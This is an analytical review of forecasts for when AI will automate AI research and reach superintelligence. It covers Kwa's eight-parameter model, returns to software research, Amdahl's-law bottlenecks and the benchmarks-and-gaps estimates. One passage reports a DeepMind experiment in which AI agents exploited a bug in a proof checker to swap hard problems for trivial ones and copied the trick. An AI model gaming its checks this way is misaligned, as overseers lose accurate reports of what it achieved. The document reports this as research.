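The simpler model introduced earlier, from Thomas Kwa's February 2026 note for METR, leaves out the wider economy and predicts only when AI will automate AI research. It has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. Kwa objected in particular to how much the larger model depends on time horizon. He said that changing a single setting, which controls whether the growth of time horizon accelerates, could move that model's forecast for an Automated Coder (AC) from 2028 to 2049.

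Kwa's first equation gives *f*, the share of research tasks that AI can do:

f = σ(v × (log E − log E₅₀))

E is effective compute, E₅₀ is the level at which AI can do half the tasks, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. The parameter *v* is how quickly automation rises with capability. To go from 50% to 73% automation, effective compute has to rise by a factor of e^(1/v).

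The second equation gives the growth of software efficiency, S:

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

L is human research labour and C is compute. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so Kwa divides L by 1 − f. The exponents α and ζ are the returns to labour and to compute, and β plays the same role as in the AI Futures Model. Better software raises effective compute and therefore f, and a higher f speeds up software research.

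Kwa calls his settings educated guesses, drawn from other models and from asking people. In each simulation he draws the uncertain ones independently from these ranges:

| Setting | Value or range |
|---|---|
| Growth of software efficiency in January 2026 | Fivefold a year |
| Share of research tasks automated in January 2026 | 25% to 50% |
| Slowness of automation, 1/v | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Labour's share of the returns, α/(α + ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
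| Combined returns, α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| Difficulty of finding new ideas, β | 0.3 to 1 |
| Human research labour | Doubles each year until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| Compute | Grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then more and more slowly |

The median date for more than 99% automation of AI research is late 2032, although it is given as mid-2032 elsewhere in the note. By 2035, in most simulations, research output reaches 300 to 3,000 times its starting level and software efficiency reaches 1,000 to 10 million times its starting level.

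The date is most sensitive to β and to 1/v, the slowness of automation. Going from 50% to 99% automation takes about 1,000 times as much effective compute at the fast end of Kwa's range for 1/v, and about 240 million times as much at the slow end. But he found that neither parameter could easily delay the median past 2036 by itself. With β at 0.9, for example, the median was 2034. He concluded that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. That is a strong conclusion to draw from about 15 hours' work. Kwa also doubts that anyone can test the model against the past, because AI did very little AI research before 2025.

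### How much of the forecast depends on taste

Kwa deliberately left out three things that make takeoff fast in the AI Futures Model. His model has no superexponential growth in time horizon, because it doesn't use time horizon at all. AI also never automates all coding in his model, since *f* approaches 100% without reaching it. In the AI Futures Model, the automation curve is set to level off at 105%, so AI systems can do every coding task at some finite level of effective compute. Finally, Kwa omits superhuman research taste. He regards early taste as part of the planning that coding requires and ignores any taste beyond that.

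His date is still close to those the AI Futures Project gave two months earlier, when Kokotajlo expected a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2031 and Lifland expected an AC in mid-2032. So a forecaster can expect AI to do nearly all AI research by the early 2030s without assuming superhuman taste.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because Kwa took some of his settings from the models he was simplifying. His changes also move the date in opposite directions. He leaves out better taste as an input, which makes the forecast later. But he does not require AI systems to master taste separately, which could make it earlier, and he lets extra labour keep raising research output without the AI Futures Model's ceiling, which also makes it earlier.

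In Kwa's model, more compute produces much of the research speedup that taste produces in the AI Futures Model. With his ranges, α lies between about 0.1 and 0.35. At 99% automation, human labour on the remaining tasks is 100 times as concentrated, but that raises research output only 1.6-fold to fivefold. He projects that compute will grow about a thousandfold by 2035, which by itself would raise research output roughly 35- to 440-fold. Kwa notes that compute contributes more than labour in his simulations. His forecast therefore doesn't rely on superhuman taste, but it does depend on developers continuing to add chips at close to the rate he assumes.

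Taste matters much more for what happens after Kwa's milestone. An AI could do 99% of research tasks without being better than a good human researcher at any of them. People would still do the last 1%, and in Kwa's equation their work would still limit the pace of research. Superintelligence requires AI far beyond the best humans, and a share of tasks cannot measure that because it stops at 100%. Kwa accordingly presents his model as a forecast of when an AC or SAR will arrive, and says takeoff could be faster than it predicts if superhuman taste makes research orders of magnitude more efficient.

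Davidson also needed a separate argument to get from full automation to superintelligence. He expected the first fully capable AI systems to increase the labour available for software research more than tenfold. Software efficiency was already doubling about once a year, so the next doubling would take a month or less, and superintelligence would probably follow within a year.

### Returns to software research

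In their later work for Forethought, Davidson and Houlden describe this last stage with *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research input to date doubles. Suppose AI has taken over the research and the amount of compute is fixed. A doubling of software efficiency then allows the developer to run twice as many AI researchers. To double efficiency again, total research input has to rise by a factor of 2^(1/r). With twice the workforce, the next doubling takes

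2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last one. At an *r* of 1.4, each doubling takes 18% less time than the one before. At 0.7, it takes 35% more.

The Full Takeoff Model used an *r* of about 1.25 for software, which Davidson fitted to what he called a shaky estimate of growth in research spending. Epoch AI's data on image-recognition systems gave about 1.4. Both are above 1, but not by enough to settle whether software alone could drive a takeoff. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that experts disagree about this because the empirical work has relied on flawed data and models.

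The AI Futures Project objects that efficiency data leave out new capabilities. Efficiency is usually measured by how much less compute a developer needs to match an old result. If researchers learn to train an AI system to use a computer for hours at a time, the system becomes far more useful, but the compute needed to match last year's test score may not fall. An *r* based only on such scores would then be too low, and the forecast takeoff would be too slow.

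The data could also mislead in the opposite direction. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that better algorithms have helped mainly at large scale. In the extreme case they describe, an algorithm improves an AI system only to the extent that the developer has enough training compute to exploit it. The data come from years when training compute grew severalfold annually, so they could exaggerate what better algorithms would achieve on a fixed number of chips. However, developers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they were planning large runs.

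### Whether the loop can sustain itself yet

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI is already improving itself strongly enough for progress to accelerate with no growth in human labour or compute. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. It requires the product of three quantities to exceed 1:

(return to research) × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to software efficiency) > 1

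Each quantity is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. The return to research plays the same role as *r*. Its estimate comes from comparing the growth of software efficiency with the growth of research inputs. Both appear to have roughly tripled each year, which gives a value of 1. With capability measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the estimate for the third quantity is 6.5, so doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

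The product exceeds 1 only if the second quantity is greater than 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Each extra point on the index would therefore have to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

The paper's estimate is rough and based on surveys, because it has almost no direct evidence on this. Anthropic's systems gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8. At the start of that period, studies had not established that AI made engineers any faster. In the April 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold speed-up, which is about 9% per point, compounded. Staff would have had to report roughly a tenfold speed-up to reach the threshold.

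The true figure could well be lower than 9%. The authors think staff probably overestimated the speed-up, and labour is only one input to research. Lifland and colleagues later estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7. If progress rises in proportion to research effort, that would give only about 3% per point over the same 16 points.

But 9% is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful for research. If three-quarters of the proportional gain came in the last eight points, the recent figure would be about 13%, close to the threshold.

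The threshold is also uncertain. If software efficiency has grown tenfold a year, as the highest of their estimates suggests, and research inputs have grown only threefold, the return to research is about 2.1. The threshold then falls to about 7% per point, and the survey-based estimate exceeds it. But research inputs may also have grown faster, which would lower the return, since OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had risen 100-fold in six months.

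The evidence so far therefore leans slightly against a self-sustaining acceleration. Two of the authors wrote in a July note for METR (2026) that the calibration was "very loose" and that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The test also excludes growth in compute, so failing it does not mean that progress will slow.

### When the last tasks differ from the first

A model that tracks only the share of tasks automated needs fewer guesses than one that tracks several skills, and it can use more kinds of evidence. Kwa suggests estimating today's share from records of how people use coding agents, trials that compare work with and without AI, or surveys asking staff how much faster they work with AI. His model has only eight parameters, so readers can easily see that most of the disagreement over his forecast date would come from two of them.

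This simplicity depends on a strong assumption about the tasks that AI can't yet do. On Kwa's curve, going from 99% to 99.9% automation takes about the same proportional increase in effective compute as going from 90% to 99%. He reasons that once AI does more than half the research, each further step in capability should automate a constant fraction of what is left. This is plausible if the remaining tasks are longer or more intricate versions of the earlier ones, but much less plausible if they consist of choosing a research direction or learning something for which no training data exist. Two companies that have each automated 90% of their research could therefore need very different amounts of further progress to reach 99%.

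Cunningham and colleagues show how this could mislead someone who extrapolates from an early acceleration. Suppose training an AI system involves two processes that cost the same amount, and AI can improve only one of them. At first, progress may speed up enough to look self-sustaining. But even if AI makes that process free, total efficiency only doubles, and progress stalls until AI can improve the other process too. Cunningham and colleagues expect such spurts because AI is likely to help most where researchers can check results cheaply, as when they make an existing system run faster, and less with new architectures, which are expensive to test.

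They also separate the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that the rest of the economy uses. The feedback loop needs only the narrow ones, so AI systems could keep getting better at raising benchmark scores while their judgement, or their ability to learn in unfamiliar settings, improved much more slowly. A model with a single automated share for all tasks cannot represent this difference. They add that narrow progress might still lead to broad progress, because a system built to raise benchmark scores could discover an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples and keeps learning while in use, which would help with many of the remaining tasks.

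## The view that research needs more abilities than these models count

AI companies do much more than write code and choose experiments. Their staff also collect and clean data, design evaluations, manage training runs, check that new systems are safe, and try them out by hand to learn what test scores don't show. Steve Newman, who writes the blog Second Thoughts, made this one of his main objections to the *AI 2027* forecasts in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl’s Law* (2025). He expects the list of tasks to grow as training becomes more complicated. For example, teaching an AI system legal analysis or business planning may require separate ways of producing practice material and grading answers, probably with help from experts in those fields.

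Some of these activities will be harder to automate than others. If nobody can reliably grade an AI system's work on subjective tasks, faster coding will do little to improve that work. In Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*, Newman adds that some problems appear only when people use a product on a large scale. Waymo, Google's self-driving car project, rented a parking lot in San Francisco for its idle cars, and the crowded cars started honking at one another in the middle of the night, which the developers had evidently not foreseen. A company would have little time to learn from such surprises during a very fast takeoff, so it would have to catch nearly all of them in simulated tests.

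### What a bottleneck does to the speed of research

Newman's title refers to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. The part of a process that doesn't get faster limits the speed of the whole, so if a share *s* of the work stays at its old speed, the total speed-up can't exceed 1/*s*. Kokotajlo and Lifland put AI R&D uplift at 25 for a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), 250 for a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) and 2,000 for artificial superintelligence (ASI). For an uplift of 2,000, the work that AI doesn't speed up would have to take less than 0.05% of the original time, which is 72 seconds of a 40-hour week. Newman points out that Amdahl's law often limits engineers even when they try to make a system just twice as fast.

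How much a bottleneck matters depends on how well extra work of one kind can make up for a shortage of another. Suppose AI speeds up 80% of the work 100-fold and the other 20% only 2-fold. The kind of formula that the AI Futures Model uses to combine coding tasks gives a total speed-up of

U = (0.8 × 100^ρ + 0.2 × 2^ρ)^(1/ρ)

As before, a lower ρ means that the two kinds of work are worse substitutes.

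| Substitution parameter ρ | Total speed-up | Total if the 80% became infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| −1 | 9.3 | 10 |
| −0.155 | 37 | About 65,000 |

A value of −1 gives the same answer as Amdahl's law. A project that used to take 100 hours now takes 0.8 hours for the fast part and 10 for the slow part, so it is 9.3 times faster overall. Making the fast part ten times faster again would raise the total speed-up only to 9.9, while doubling the speed of the slow part would raise it to 17.

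The −2 result assumes the company leaves its people and compute where they are. If it could move them freely to the slow work, the total would be about 15, although adding people to a task has diminishing returns.

The values −2 and −0.155 come from the AI Futures Model, but neither is an estimate of how well faster coding can make up for slow data collection or slow evaluation. The economists Jones and Tonetti find that in the economy as a whole, automation accelerates growth very slowly because of "weak links" among tasks. This finding favours the lower values, but their model covers the production of goods as well as ideas, and a single company's research may be more flexible.

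Today's uplift can't settle the matter either. METR's *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output* calculates that researchers who produce eight times as much code have an uplift of about 2.8, almost regardless of how well coding substitutes for other work. If it substitutes poorly, researchers will spend less of their time on coding, so each hour of coding must produce more than eight times as much code as before. That larger speedup roughly offsets the lower value of the extra code. Forecasters who disagree about ρ can therefore agree about present uplift but expect very different speeds later.

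### The reply that better experiments multiply everything

Kokotajlo and Lifland had already replied to this objection in their 2025 forecast. They imagine an AI system that is far better than people at choosing experiments but worse at implementing them. If implementation takes half of researchers' time and gets no faster, Amdahl's law limits the speed-up from saving time on other tasks to a factor of 2. Better selection can push the speed-up past 2 because it also raises the value of all the work. In the example with ρ at −1, experiments worth five times as much would raise the total from 9.3 to 46.

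Second Thoughts shows how several gains of this kind could multiply to the 2,500-fold uplift in the *AI 2027* scenario. The AI systems would choose experiments 10 times as well, learn 5 times as much from each one, avoid the bugs that waste half of the experiments, and use 1/25 as much compute for each. Newman considers any one of these gains a remarkable achievement.

Whether the reply works depends on what the slow work is for. If the company has to do it once per experiment, the reply is sound, because better choices mean fewer experiments for the same progress and so less of the slow work. It fails for work that each improvement needs no matter how many experiments led to it. A company that finds a better algorithm still has to train the next system and test it for safety, and may have to collect new data. Suppose 90% of the work depends on the number of experiments and 10% on the number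 of improvements. If selection becomes T times as good, the speed-up is

1 / (0.9/T + 0.1)

Choosing ten times as well makes research 5.3 times as fast, and even perfect selection can't make it more than ten times as fast. Companies could get around this limit by saving up improvements and putting many into one training run, but they would wait longer to benefit from each.

The reply also depends on when AI systems acquire the taste to choose experiments well, because until then their choices can't make up for the slow parts of research. Newman thinks they will acquire it long after they learn to implement experiments, and the AI Futures Project expects the same order.

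The possible gain from taste is also uncertain. One commenter on Newman's post guessed that the best employee at an AI company uses compute ten times as well as the median one. An AI system two further tenfold jumps above the best employee would then be 100 times as good as that person. Lifland's August 2026 figure for a similar gap is 4, so two jumps of that size would make the system only 16 times as good.

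### What "superhuman AI researcher" covers

Some of the dispute was about definitions. Newman had assumed that a SAR was superhuman only at the work of people with the job title "AI researcher", which would leave everyone else's work as a bottleneck. He explains how the replies changed his mind in *Updates from comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, suggested reading each milestone as a statement about an AI system's weakest necessary skill. On this reading, a superhuman coder (SC) has to beat human engineers at every engineering task, and a SAR has to beat human researchers at whatever would otherwise hold the research back.

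Newman accepted this and withdrew his claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress after each milestone. But a broader milestone is harder to reach, so he thought he might have to predict a later date for it. On this reading, the missing abilities delay the start of takeoff but don't slow it once it begins.

The breadth of the milestones is still unclear. Lifland said that they covered everything researchers and engineers currently do to make AI systems better at AI research. He was inclined to leave out work that other staff do. His main example was data collection, which he wanted to treat separately. He also said he had not put much effort into defining the range of activities. Data collection is one of Newman's main examples, so leaving it out removes a possible bottleneck from the definition without showing that AI can do the work. Greenblatt thought a SAR would probably have to compete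 with the best human experts at basically everything except vision. Newman concluded that people would then have to build something close to superhuman at everything without a SAR's help.

The same difficulty applies to the SC, which *AI 2027* expected to speed up AI progress about fivefold. Second Thoughts argues that automating 80% of an engineer's work would speed up progress by much less. Even if AI did that 80% instantly, the remaining 20% would limit engineering to five times its old speed, and shortages of compute and data would further reduce the effect on research. The first system to speed up progress fivefold would therefore need very broad skills or better taste than the people it works with, and developers would have to build it with help only from weaker AI systems.

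Lifland answers that AI systems will gain these skills at close to the same time. A coding project that takes months has few intermediate results that a computer can check, so training an AI system to do it is about as hard as training one for vaguer kinds of work. A system that masters such projects must know how to approach a large problem and notice when it is going wrong, and he expects this judgement to carry over to other jobs. If he is right, the forecast date for coding already allows for most of the time needed to develop the other skills. But this holds only if the forecaster bases that date on long, vague projects, and the available data come mostly from short, well-defined ones.

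### Skills that no benchmark measures

Newman suspects that tasks that are easy to benchmark are also easy to train AI systems on. A benchmark needs answers that a computer can grade, and automatic grades also make good training signals. Once a benchmark exists, developers work to raise their scores on it. Skills such as seeing what matters in a messy situation, or asking a colleague instead of guessing, get less attention. Nobody has a score for these skills, so a forecaster can't see how quickly they are improving. If automation requires them, assuming that they improve as fast as benchmark scores would make the forecast too early.

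*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) gives one of the few measurements of this lag. Nikola Jurkovic compared the messier tasks in METR's tests with the tidier ones. On tasks of less than an hour, the best AI system in February 2025 succeeded at about 60% of the messier tasks, a rate an earlier system had passed on the tidier ones 15 months before. On longer tasks the lag was seven months. AI had therefore improved at messy work too, roughly a year behind tidy work, and a constant lag of this size would delay a forecast by about a year. But these are only two comparisons, and even the messier tasks came from a test suite, so AI may be further behind on work that nobody can grade.

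### A forecast that adds the missing abilities

Lifland and Jurkovic's "benchmarks and gaps" forecast for *AI 2027* tried to estimate how long each missing ability would take. It starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks with automatic scores, of which the forecasters used five. They extrapolated past scores to the level they thought the best human could reach in eight hours, and expected AI systems to get there in 2026. Such a system would still need a lot of supervision on real eight-hour tasks. The forecasters then listed the gaps between that system and an SC and estimated how many months each would take at the 2024 rate of AI progress. Two forecasters from the company FutureSearch gave their own estimates:

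| Gap after the benchmark | What the system must also be able to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Complete software projects that take people about a month, with clear instructions and tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Engineering complexity | Work in codebases of over 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback loops | Work from a vague description, with no tests provided | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
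| Parallel projects | Handle several projects that depend on one another | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialisation | Do the exact projects of a leading AI company | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | Run 30 times as many agents as the company has engineers, each working 30 times as fast | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Other gaps | Overcome whatever the forecasters had not thought of | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians, in months | | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

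The ranges are very wide. Lifland's 80% interval for feedback loops runs from less than a month to almost four years.

The forecasters added the gaps together, although AI systems presumably improve at all these skills at once. They defined each milestone as the previous one plus a further difficulty, and counted only the time still needed after the previous milestone. Adding up the full time needed to learn each skill from the start would give far too long a total, because the slowest skill would set the date. Lifland estimates only 1.4 months for parallel projects because he thinks a system that has crossed the earlier gaps already has most of the skills. In the simulation, the forecasters also assumed that when one gap takes a long time, the others tend to as well, and that AI help would shorten all of them.

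With Lifland's numbers, this method gave a median of December 2028 for an SC. The simpler method in the same forecast extended METR's time horizon until it was long enough for an SC. According to the AI Futures Project, the simpler method gives January 2027 if the time horizon grows faster than exponentially and September 2028 if it grows exponentially. Listing the abilities separately seems to delay the forecast by three months to almost two years.

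However, the two dates for the simpler method come from single runs with every setting at its median, while December 2028 is the median of many simulations. The simpler method's median across simulations was August 2027, so the fair difference is 16 months. In May 2025 Lifland revised both methods, mainly to account better for diminishing returns to research. The medians became February 2029 and March 2030, 13 months apart. The revision moved them by 18 and 15 months, about as much as listing the abilities did. The forecasters later reported another bug, which had exaggerated how much AI would speed up progress before an SC arrived and had changed the model's median by about nine months.

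FutureSearch's median with the benchmarks-and-gaps method was 2032. Its three forecasters gave 2033 after allowing for factors outside the model, with an 80% interval from 2027 to beyond 2050. FutureSearch's date is later than Lifland's even though it expected the time-horizon gap to close sooner. The difference comes from the other gaps, especially feedback loops, unlisted difficulties, complex code and cost.

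On RE-Bench, AI agents checked their scores about 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for human experts. Much of the agents' success came from making small changes and seeing whether the score went up, which they couldn't do on tasks without a score. FutureSearch thought later systems would probably depend less on this. But they would also have to remember what dozens of people in the company wanted, balance those wishes, and keep up as they changed. FutureSearch also worried that an AI system might need to understand a million lines of complex code to make one change correctly, and that developers might struggle to generate realistic training data for such code.

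Lifland agreed in part. He had repeatedly seen AI systems do better than he expected on tasks that are easy to check, but help less with real work than he would have predicted from their scores. He still allowed only six months for feedback loops, reasoning that a system that can finish very large projects must already have dealt with a lot of poor feedback.

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project expected a SAR in 2027. If it was right, FutureSearch's dates were several years too late. But the forecast relied on METR's estimate of Anthropic's overall pace, which doesn't show which of the gaps have closed.

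The estimates for unlisted difficulties have the least support because the forecasters had no data on gaps they couldn't name. Newman would add time to these estimates because complicated projects usually take longer than planned, even when the planners allow for delays. Kokotajlo accepted that this could be a bias. Another *AI 2027* forecaster replied that his median for human-level AI had moved from about 2060 to 2031 in three years, so adding more time for delays would have made his earlier forecast worse.

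### How a long time horizon can stand in for tacit knowledge

The simpler method can account for tacit knowledge by requiring a long time horizon. Tacit knowledge is what experienced staff know about their code, colleagues and past failures but have not written down.

METR measures its tasks by how long they take skilled people who are new to the project. When METR tested this on its own code, newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as insiders to resolve problems. An AI system that completes a task METR records as ten hours might therefore have done only what an insider could do in half an hour to two hours. A forecaster estimating when AI could replace insiders can require a longer time horizon on METR's tasks.

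Lifland and Jurkovic explain that Lifland thought an SC would need a horizon of six months on real work, measured against the best people. He raised this to ten years on METR's tests because the tests leave out difficulties such as poor feedback, and because METR's human testers were not always experts and had little background knowledge. This adds about 4.3 doublings, or 19 months at his doubling time of four and a half months. In the other method, his estimates for complex code, feedback loops, parallel projects, specialisation and unlisted difficulties add up to 17.6 months. The two methods therefore add almost the same amount of time for missing abilities. Because both methods' dates already include most of this effect, comparing the dates understates how much the abilities matter to the forecast.

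Lifland's later requirement of about 125 years for an Automated Coder (AC) is also easier to understand as an allowance of this kind. No company has a coding project that resembles a METR task and would take one engineer 125 years. The requirement reflects how much better an AI system would have to be at tidy tasks before he would trust it with untidy ones. His 80% interval for an SC ran from one month to 1,200 years, so he was very unsure how large the allowance should be.

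This approach works only if the missing ability improves as time horizon grows. An AI system that forgot everything after each task might complete ten-year projects when given full written instructions and still know nothing about the company it worked for. Lifland also noted that familiarity matters less on longer tasks, because a newcomer has time to learn the background. The 5- to 18-fold difference may therefore be too large an allowance for a project that takes months.

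### Continual learning and data efficiency

Employees acquire tacit knowledge by learning all the time. An AI system can keep notes and read them later, but most of its learning happens in training, before deployment. Continual learning would let it keep improving while it works. When the AI Futures Project released its model, Kokotajlo singled out two limitations of AI systems: their lack of continual learning and their low data efficiency, which is how much they learn from each example. He was unimpressed by most other claimed limitations because AI developers had overcome so many supposed limits in the previous ten years.

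He thought developers had made some progress on both, though perhaps they had come only a small part of the way to human level. He also found it plausible that both would reach human level within a few years.

He thinks AI research might not need either, because other methods could compensate. A developer runs many copies of an AI system and can train the next version on what all of them have done, so each copy may not need to learn much from a single example. In place of continual learning, a system could keep very large collections of files to consult while working. The developer could also update the system regularly and quickly build new training tasks for whatever it needed to learn. Kokotajlo expected future systems to train on far more varied tasks, many of them far longer than today's.

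These substitutes seem most convincing for work that happens often. If thousands of copies debug training code every day, the next version can learn from all their mistakes. An AI company chooses a major research direction only a few times a year and may wait months to find out whether it chose well, so even many copies would provide few examples. Files can't supply knowledge that nobody recorded, although this would matter less as AI agents took over the work and kept full records.

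Kokotajlo's other reason is that once AI speeds up research, the missing abilities should follow soon. Whether they do depends on how much AI speeds up the research that produces them. Judea Pearl published belief propagation, a method for reasoning about probabilities, in 1982. Computers of the 1960s could have run it, so more compute or faster programmers might not have led to it any sooner. But Robert Gallager had already published essentially the same method in 1962, for correcting errors in transmitted data. An AI system that had read Gallager's paper and a description of Pearl's problem might have connected them years earlier. AI could therefore speed up the search for new ideas without being especially original, at least when part of the answer has already been published.

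Suppose human-level continual learning would take ten years of research at today's pace. If AI speeds all of that research up fivefold, it takes two years. If half the work is finding new ideas and AI speeds up only the other half, it takes six years.

The missing abilities may also matter more after a SAR is built than before. In the exchange that Newman collected in *Updates from comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Lifland gave two reasons to expect a superhuman researcher's skills to spread to other fields. Planning and persistence learned in research should transfer, and a system with superhuman data efficiency could quickly learn whatever a new field required. If developers build a SAR without superhuman data efficiency, as Kokotajlo thinks they might, the second reason doesn't apply until the SAR's own research produces that efficiency.

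## The view that automating AI research would not produce general superintelligence

A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) could be excellent at improving AI systems but poor at running a hospital or negotiating a contract. Most takeoff forecasts assume this gap would close quickly. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), estimates a chance of at least 60% that AI will be able to build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. In the *AI 2027* scenario, superintelligence in every cognitive field follows the SAR within months.

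Tom Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, does not dispute that AI may soon automate AI research. He doubts that a data centre full of AI researchers, largely cut off from the economy, would then learn to cure Alzheimer's disease or manage a large company. His argument has five steps:

1. AI systems become good at most things only through practice.
2. AI companies lack the data their systems would need to practise most things.
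3. Learning more from each example doesn't help where no examples exist.
4. Simulation can't supply the missing practice, because an AI system can't grade work it doesn't yet understand, and because some information appears only when real people make choices in a market.
5. In most fields other than coding, the data will therefore come only from using AI systems throughout the economy.

### Practice and data

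Reed supports the first step by pointing to how uneven AI skills are. He notes that AI systems can outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam but can't practise law, and that they lose at tic-tac-toe. He also notes that developers now add skills through reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful attempts, and that each kind of task needs its own training environment. According to Mechanize, a company that builds these environments, one engineer spends about a week on each to fix a single observed failure. Reed thinks developers would not work this way if skills spread easily from one field to another. But a developer might pay for a week of engineering to get a skill now, even if its next system would have acquired it anyway.

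The second step depends on the difference between a description of a task and a record of someone doing it. Code on the internet is a record of programmers' work. For most other jobs, the internet mainly offers advice and commentary, and Reed compares training on these to training a chess program on articles about chess instead of games. He guesses that if the internet had never existed, getting AI systems to their present level at coding would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour. He thinks most fields are now in the position coding would have been in without the internet.

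Reed is right that better data efficiency is useless where there are no data at all, but few fields have none. Companies hold emails, contracts, designs and sales records that AI developers can't see, and Reed expects the owners of such data to become powerful. A system that learned a thousand times as much from each example could do a lot with a few hundred examples. His third step is therefore convincing for work that nobody records, but much less so for work whose records are private.

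### What an isolated developer would optimise

Researchers who can't observe real results have to rely on tests. Reed expects automated researchers to run into Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. These researchers would keep whichever changes raised test scores, and the resulting system would look superintelligent in the laboratory but fall short in real use. He notes that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a set of tasks from real software projects.

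*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, describes an experiment in which this happened in mathematics. A group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents objected and tried to alert the organisers, but they had no way to stop the rest.

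These examples show that automated tests can give misleading scores, but they come from coding and mathematics, where AI has progressed fastest. AI coders became useful even though the tests used to grade them were often wrong. Poor tests may therefore slow progress in other fields without preventing it, especially if developers keep correcting the tests.

Better tests would do less to answer Reed's point about markets. A simulated customer has only the preferences its developer gives it, and nobody knows what real customers will choose until they do. He compares this to preparing for a twelve-hour board game and finding his plans useless within minutes because of the other players' moves.

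An AI system that learned quickly on the job might not need training on every task in advance. Reed replies that developers need a varied set of real problems to tell which learning algorithm is best. But the problems may not have to be real. Genewein and colleagues cite DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, a general-purpose agent trained on a very large, automatically generated set of simple tasks. In *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), systems that practised learning from mathematics textbooks also improved at finding and applying unfamiliar information in other fields. Systems that trained on the same kind of problems with fixed reading material did not consistently improve in other fields. Practice at learning therefore seems to carry over better than practice at solving problems, although every trained system became worse at carrying out set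 procedures.

### The argument that AI research needs broad abilities

Reed assumes that AI can master AI research while remaining weak elsewhere. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt this in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They argue that research jobs require so many abilities that AI will automate a large share of ordinary work first.

They examined 14 tasks that a US occupational survey lists for medical scientists, and judged that reasoning with words, mathematics or code would be enough for only six. It was enough for one of the five most important tasks, while the others involve handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples or directing long studies. They also had GPT-4.5 classify the tasks in 12 research occupations, and concluded that full automation would require AI systems to operate software, coordinate with people, manage long projects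 and handle physical equipment.

The argument is weaker for AI research than for medicine. AI researchers run their experiments on computers, so they don't need laboratory skills. They do need to manage long projects and coordinate with colleagues, and many office jobs require the same abilities. Whether AI research is automated before or after those jobs depends on how much of each ability it requires, which a list of tasks can't show.

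Erdil and Barnett also think that automating AI research wouldn't dramatically accelerate progress by itself, because researchers need experiments as well as ideas. They cite an estimate that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in US manufacturing is 0.7, which means that each can only partly replace the other. If AI research had the same elasticity and depended equally on researchers and experiments, unlimited researchers with a fixed supply of experiments would raise output only about fivefold. More experiments would require more chips, and AI could speed up chip production only if many other industries used it too. Erdil and Barnett admit that manufacturing is weak evidence about AI research. The AI Futures Model likewise caps the gain from coding labour, though better research taste can take progress past the cap.

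### Two ways to delay general ability

The usual forecast is that the SAR arrives first and TED-AI, which can do 95% of remote jobs, arrives some time later. Erdil and Barnett expect that once AI can do a researcher's whole job, it will also be able to do most other jobs. On their view, AI automates much of the general workforce before the SAR arrives, and the SAR and TED-AI arrive close together.

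Suppose a model predicts a SAR in 2028 and TED-AI in 2029. If Reed is right, the SAR might still arrive in 2028 but TED-AI only in 2035, which stretches the interval from one year to seven. If Erdil and Barnett are right, both might arrive around 2035, with almost no interval between them. The two views give about the same date for TED-AI but imply opposite things about takeoff. In Reed's case, AI companies would have superhuman researchers for years while most other work still needed people. In Erdil and Barnett's case, AI would transform the labour market before it fully automated AI research.

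Reed gives no dates. Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, gives a median estimate of about 20 years, or around 2045, for the full automation of remote work. If AI research were among the last remote jobs that AI could do, a SAR would arrive almost two decades later than the AI Futures Project now expects.

In a 2025 reply to Erdil and Barnett, Kokotajlo and Lifland agreed that AI research takes broad abilities. They still expected developers to automate it early, because developers have a strong incentive and easy access to data, and the work is almost entirely cognitive. They added that coding had already proved one of the easiest jobs to automate.

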